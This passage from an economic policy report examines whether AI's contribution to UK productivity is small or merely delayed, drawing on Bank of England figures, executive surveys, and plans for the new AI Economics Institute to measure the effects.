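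This does not show that AI made them more productive. A well-run firm with money to spare is more likely to try new technology, and its latest accounts may cover a year before it adopted AI. A stronger study would follow firms from before they adopted AI and compare them with similar firms that adopted it later. No such study of British firms appears to exist.

Yotzov and colleagues cite a Danish study that came closer to measuring effects directly. Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbots had had almost no effect on earnings or employment in Denmark by 2024. The Danish study did not measure output, however, and the tools have improved a great deal since.

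### Are the gains small, or just late?

If AI's benefits are simply small, the 0.1 to 0.2 points a year that the Bank calculated may continue. By 2030 AI would then have added about 0.6% to 1.2% to output since 2024, or £17 billion to £34 billion. The slow scenario gives about £36 billion after subtracting the 2024 gain as before, just above the top of that range.

Light use could explain small gains. The British executives in the survey used AI for an average of 1.4 hours a week. If it made that work 30% quicker, as the OECD's economists assumed, each would save about 36 minutes, or 1.6% of a 37-hour week. Their staff may use it more or less. BCG estimates that even broad use of off-the-shelf tools would add only about 0.3 points a year to productivity growth, compared with 0.8 points if the most exposed industries also built AI into the way they work.

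The gains may instead be late because firms must first reorganise. Bailey told reporters in February 2026 that there would be a lag between firms taking up AI and any rise in productivity, according to Newsquawk's *BoE Governor Bailey (Q&A), asked about AI adoption's impact on productivity* (2026). The American manufacturers in McElheran and colleagues' study went through such a delay. Investment has already risen in Britain. City AM's *Digital investment nearly doubles since 2019 yet AI’s growth contributions questioned* reports that British businesses spent about £11.6 billion on digital infrastructure in 2024, up from £6.3 billion in 2019.

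Executives expect AI to raise productivity much more over the next three years than it did over the last three. Those in the UK predicted a 1.9% rise by about the end of 2028, which is close to the rapid scenario, in which AI adds 1.8% over the same period.

However, they also expected AI to reduce employment at their firms by 1.4%, so their output would rise by only about 0.5%. About two thirds of the job reduction would come from hiring fewer people. Firms were already describing this to the Bank of England's regional staff early in 2026, and the Bank's *Agents' summary of business conditions* (2026) reports that more firms were using automation and AI to raise productivity and avoid taking on extra staff. The country would get the full 1.9% only if the people these firms did not hire found equally productive work elsewhere, perhaps in new firms, which the survey does not cover.

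Managers' forecasts may also be too hopeful. In early 2025 the British panel expected AI to add 1.5% to productivity over the following three years. At an even pace, about half of that gain would have come by autumn 2026, but firms then reported a gain of only 0.5% over the previous three years. The forecast could still be right if most of the gain comes in 2027 and early 2028.

The two explanations predict different things for 2027 to 2030:

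- **If the gains are small,** AI will keep adding 0.1 to 0.2 points a year, and firms that adopted it early will stop improving faster than the rest.
- **If the gains are late,** AI's contribution will grow every year. In the rapid scenario it rises from about 0.5 points in 2027 to 1.1 in 2030. Early adopters should pull ahead of similar firms, first in the industries most exposed to AI.

The evidence that the gain is late is slightly better than it was a year ago, because the gain that firms report rose from just under 0.3% to about 0.5%. Part of that increase could be a change of mood among managers who read about AI every day. A delay is also hard to disprove, since people who expect the gain can always ask for another year, though that will be harder by 2028. If AI is still adding only 0.2 points a year then, the rapid scenario will be out of reach for 2030, and probably the medium one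 too.

### How the government plans to check

DSIT promised in the explainer to update its estimate, but set no date. It also said it would monitor the training programme to measure the economic returns more accurately. Now that DSIT has been broken up, it is not obvious which department has to do either.

The AI Economics Institute is the most likely body to do the work. The government's policy paper *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026) gives it the job of collecting and analysing evidence on AI's economic effects and modelling how different paths for AI could affect the whole economy. The institute, which does not set policy, has also taken over DSIT's Future of Work Unit, which was already studying AI and jobs, and the unit's access to LinkedIn data.

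The policy paper came out alongside a prospectus for the institute's research and a joint statement with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft. These set out plans and contain no new estimate of the gain. The four companies are to share information on AI use and join a working group that the government planned to set up by the end of June 2026. More than 20 employers, including BT, Accenture and EDF, promised data.

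Such data will show what people use AI for, but not whether their employers produce more as a result. An AI company can count the contracts a law firm drafts with its chatbot, but it cannot see the firm's revenue or number of solicitors. Large employers that volunteer their data are also unlikely to be typical, since firms with good results have more reason to share them.

Tax and survey records would be more useful. The ONS has firms' survey answers about AI, and HM Revenue and Customs, the tax authority, holds payroll and turnover records for most of the same firms. By linking the two, the institute could compare firms' output per worker before and after they adopted AI, with later adopters as the comparison group. The institute has said it will explore with both bodies what data they could make available for research. It has also said it will publish "selected analysis" where this supports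 open debate, so outsiders may not see everything it finds.
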